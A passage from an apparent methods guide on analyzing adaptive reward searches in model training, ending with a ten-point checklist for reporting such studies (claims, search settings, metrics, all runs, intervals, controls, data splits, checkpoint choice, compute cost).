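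An analyst could build a simulator in which each score depends on the previous one, as in the earlier carry-over examples. But one log is not enough to check the simulator's predictions for sequences of profiles that never occurred, so the analyst would still need fresh runs. The original method suits a search that returns to the same saved model before every round. For Princeton's design, the method is more useful for planning a search than for analyzing one.

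### A reporting checklist

A report on an adaptive reward search should give readers the following:

1. **The claim.** State whether it concerns a saved model, a profile, a mixture or the search procedure, and which of these the team chose before training.
2. **The search.** List the profiles, the controller's exact settings, the length of each round and the selection probabilities. Publish the round-by-round log.
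3. **The metrics.** Name the primary metric and the date the team fixed it. Give the rates of correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions, caught errors and false alarms for every system.
4. **Every run.** Count all the runs the team launched, including failed and development runs, and explain any exclusions.
5. **Individual scores.** Print the final score of each run as well as the average, so that readers can see collapses.
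6. **The intervals.** Say whether they cover new answers, new problems or new training runs, and how the analysis handled adaptive sampling and the choice of a winner.
7. **The controls.** Include random switching and at least one well-chosen fixed profile, with as many runs as the search.
8. **The problems.** Identify which problems trained the models, which guided the controller, which informed the researchers' decisions and which nobody used until the end.
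9. **The final model.** Explain how the team chose the checkpoint it reports.
10. **The cost.** Give the GPU-hours for training and evaluation separately, because a search needs an evaluation every round and a fixed run does not.
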